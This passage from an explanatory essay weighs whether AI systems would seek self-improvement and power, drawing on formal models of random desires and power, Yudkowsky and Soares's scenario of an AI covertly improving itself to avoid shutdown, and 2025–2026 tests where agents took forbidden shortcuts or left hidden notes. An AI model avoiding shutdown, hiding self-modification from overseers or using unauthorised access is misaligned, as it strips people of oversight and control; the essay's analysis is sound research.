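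But rivals can also make research less attractive if they can copy the results. Suppose two agents each have 100 units, can do the research described above, and care only about their share of the total output. If one does the research and keeps it secret, it makes 120 to the other's 100, and its share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. Both have reason to do the research, although if both do, their shares return to 50 per cent. But if the other agent can copy the result without using any of its own units, the one that did the research makes 120 to its rival's 150, and its share falls to about 44 per cent. Each would then prefer to wait for the other to do the research.

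Competitors might also have already taken the resources that would have made a late starter's probes worth building. Bostrom says that when a superintelligence can't rule out powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands, and may importantly qualify his examples. Tarsney similarly finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than for agents in general.

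Bostrom suggests that even if a superintelligence found no rivals, it could assign significant probability to living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. Its instrumental reasons would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. If it expected its simulators to end the simulation as soon as it launched a probe, it would have a good reason not to launch one.

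## Does it follow that an AI would pursue them?

Even if a better mind or better technology would help an agent, the agent may not try to get it. Gallow and the philosopher David Thorstad both argue that the step from usefulness to pursuit needs its own argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
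- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

A billion dollars would help Gallow do many of the things he wants. But he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. His milk-delivery AI is in a similar position, and so are most adults. Nearly everyone would benefit from being more intelligent, but few adults put much effort into it, because they have better uses for their time. An AI might have much easier ways to improve than people do, such as rewriting its own code, but it would still have to weigh the improvement against other things it could do.

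Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" often hides this step. Saying that an AI will be incentivised to improve itself could mean that the improvement would be useful or that pursuing it would be rational, and the first is much easier to show. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence against Gallow, concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size is not enough to predict what an AI will do.

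An agent's other values can limit what it will do to get a resource. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals and that he hopes to receive a salary every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors if they care at least modestly about the people in other states. An AI could likewise want faster processors and buy them instead of stealing them. This is reassuring only if the AI cares about something that theft would damage, so the catastrophic claim depends on what else the AI wants.

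### Gallow's random desires

Gallow uses a mathematical model to test whether agents would pursue Bostrom's five values. He reasons that if we can't infer what an AI wants from its intelligence, we should treat its desires as random. He assigns a random number to each way the world could turn out, as far as the AI knows, to represent how much the AI would like that outcome. The numbers all have the same expected value, and they are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. He then specifies a decision and asks what the AI would choose if it maximised expected utility.

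If an AI faces a single decision, with no further choices to follow, it is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. For example, if it can only improve itself or carry on as it is, it is equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more options, the odds can differ. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, while a third is a gamble that could equally well lead to any of four others. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and spread for every world, the AI picks each of the predictable acts about 36 per cent of the time and the gamble about 28 per cent. The gamble's expected utility is an average of four random numbers, so it tends to be middling and is seldom the best on offer. In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

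√(Σ P(*W*)²)

where P(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This comes to 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for the gamble. Gallow concludes that an AI with random desires would favour acts that leave less to chance.

He also finds a bias towards acts that open up more choices later. In one of his examples, an AI sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It has to take the last prize if it has passed over all the others. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, the AI passes over the first 80 per cent of the time, even though it is just as likely to prefer the first prize to any one of the others as to prefer that other prize to the first.

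Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or better technology because, although both can give an agent more choices, their results are hard to foresee. An AI may not know what it will choose once its mind has changed, or what it will discover through research. To that extent, he thinks it is somewhat less likely to pursue them. He also finds that in many decisions the AI would tend to keep its present desires, which counts against any enhancement that puts those desires at risk. Replying to a reader online, Gallow said that having more later choices favours pursuing them while the unpredictability of those choices counts against it, and that he had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

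Suppose an AI can either take a known prize now, or enhance itself and then choose between two projects. It might prefer either option. If its desires are normally distributed, its chance of enhancing itself depends on how many prizes are available now and how predictable the projects are.

| Known prizes available now | Chance of enhancing if each project leads to a known world | Chance of enhancing if each project could lead to any of four worlds |
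|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 60% |
| Two | 50% | 38% |

If only one prize is available, the AI will probably enhance itself even if the projects are unpredictable. If there are two, it probably won't, although enhancement is still more likely than either prize individually.

### Do real goals resemble random desires?

Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that the values an agent gives to different worlds are independent. Real goals are usually about some feature of the world, so similar worlds have similar values. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001, and won't care whether a leaf fell somewhere else. In Gallow's model, knowing that the agent likes the first world would not help us predict how much it likes the others.

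Whether an AI would pursue better technology depends on how its desires are chosen. Suppose an AI wants as much as possible of one of ten products, picked at random. It can make 100 units of any product immediately, or do some general research into manufacturing first and then make 120. It will do the research whichever product it wants. But if the AI instead has random desires over the twenty possible worlds, the value it places on a world with 120 chairs is unrelated to the value it places on one with 100. Ten of the worlds require the research and ten don't, so the AI does the research only half the time.

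Gallow responds to objections of this kind by asking which distribution of desires we should use instead, which is a fair question. Research wins in the example because every goal on the list is to have more of something, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee that. Developers do train many AIs to score as highly as possible on some measure, which makes such goals more plausible than random ones, but this is a claim about how people build AIs and needs its own evidence.

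Thorstad has a similar worry about a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. Roughly, it shows that if we swap an agent's rewards around among the states of its environment, most of the resulting agents do at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so Turner and colleagues infer that most agents would tend to avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would tend to go there.

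Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards tells us much about the agents people will build. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could describe an agent with those values reversed, but that doesn't mean he came close to being that agent. He thinks the same could be true of a superintelligence that had learned about morality from a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment.

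It is also unclear whether enhancement keeps options open in Gallow's sense, because he counts the choices an agent may face, not how much it can achieve. In another of his examples, an AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. A cleverer agent might see the best plan at once and so face fewer choices. But it might also achieve results that were previously out of reach, which Tarsney's model measures more directly.

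### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it could bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two such positions.

For example, one position might let an agent have an apple or a pear, while another also lets it have a plum. If the agent likes plums best, it chooses the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin, so it chooses the second position two-thirds of the time overall. Tarsney also proves a stronger result for positions that expand the available lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted. An agent with random goals is practically certain to choose such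 a position, and so to choose greater power.

Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining power. As in Good's proof, an agent that learns to get more information out of its existing evidence can still act as it would have before, so it loses no lotteries. He admits that this idealises the situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar result, that gaining options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can attain if its old options remain available with the same values and it gives up nothing in the process. But acquiring something usually takes time, and may change the environment or provoke a response that makes the acquisition less valuable.

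Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney allows two routes to lead to the same outcome. Gallow prefers to include the agent's choice in the description of the world, so a pear from one position and a pear from the other are different outcomes, which the agent may value differently. The fruit example then has five outcomes, three of them in the position with the plum. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent chooses that position 60 per cent of the time instead of 67, so the bias in this example is weaker but doesn't disappear.

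The larger difficulty is that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can reliably predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof can be put in terms of two technologies that affect which of ten possible outcomes occurs. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is happy with all the others will want the first technology. An agent that cares about getting just one outcome will want the second, because it gives a 25 per cent chance of success instead of about 11. Both agents want better technology, but we can't say which kind without knowing something about their goals.

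An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power would be almost as good. An agent might still not seek such power if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

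### A superintelligence with open-ended goals

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider roughly this kind of agent in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a new superintelligence with many strange preferences, some of which it could always satisfy further with more resources. They expect it to want to "push its technology to the limits of what's physically possible", run on much more powerful computers and improve its own software. It might value some of these improvements for their own sake, but they think it would want all of them anyway because they would help it solve its other problems and gather resources.

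They don't expect it to do everything at once. While humans could still shut it down, it would avoid alarming them by looking for ways to improve its code unnoticed. It would design better versions of itself only as far as it could keep them aligned with its preferences. It would favour technologies that it could deploy quickly and soon run without human help.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet Gallow's request by saying something about the AI's goals. If it has thousands of preferences and some of them are open-ended, better technology will very probably help satisfy at least a few. But they also assume that nothing else the AI wants would hold it back, because they think current training methods produce goals researchers cannot easily predict or shape.

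Thorstad thinks such goals are less likely to go badly wrong as AIs become more capable. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because an AI can give the right answer in a conversation without being motivated by it when it acts.

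### When an AI wants to improve but can't

An AI that tried hard to enhance itself might still gain little. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that wanting to become more intelligent is necessary but not sufficient for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rapidly accelerating rate. He starts from Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

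Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving it, and *R* is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount each year.

Benthall argues that prediction, which is useful for almost any goal, would become very resistant to improvement. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better evidence.

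This is a good argument against unlimited improvement by self-modification alone, but it doesn't establish how far present systems are from the limits. It also gives an AI that wants better predictions a reason to seek more hardware and data. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that agents built on large AI models can make substantial gains by improving themselves. But researchers designed these agents to improve themselves, so the gains are better evidence that AIs can do this than that they would choose to.

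### Tests on current AI systems

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents pursue convergent instrumental goals without being told to. They have mostly looked for behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources and escaping oversight. None of the tests described here isolates cognitive enhancement or technological perfection.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and the shortcut broke the rules in most of the task's eight versions. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline, and could do so through a higher-priority account that it was not supposed to use. Each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models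 accounted for about two-thirds of those.

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models were much more likely to take a shortcut when they needed it than when it was merely useful, which fits Gallow's distinction between usefulness and pursuit. The task closest to cognitive enhancement tested whether an agent would leave hidden notes for its future sessions, but that concerns memory and continuity more than better reasoning.

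In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models carry out 2,800 system administration tasks and looked for actions that went beyond what each task required. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated that between 0 and about 5 per cent of each model's runs involved power-seeking. Low rates on such short tasks are not strong evidence against Bostrom or Omohundro. Like a chess robot with only a few games left, an agent with a few small jobs to finish has little time to make up for the effort spent improving itself.

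Training an AI harder on a goal doesn't always make this behaviour more common, either. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training, using 76 prompts on topics such as shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. The share of answers showing instrumental reasoning rose from 25 per cent before reinforcement learning to 46 per cent early in it, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers from that point in training.

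In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each without assigning a task. Szeider told the agents they could do what they wanted and gave them only a memory store and a way to message the operator. No clear prediction follows from the thesis here, because an agent without a final goal has no reason to pursue instrumental ones. But some of the agents set themselves projects, and in one run GPT-5 built systems for managing its own knowledge, which might count as a modest case of an AI improving its tools unasked.
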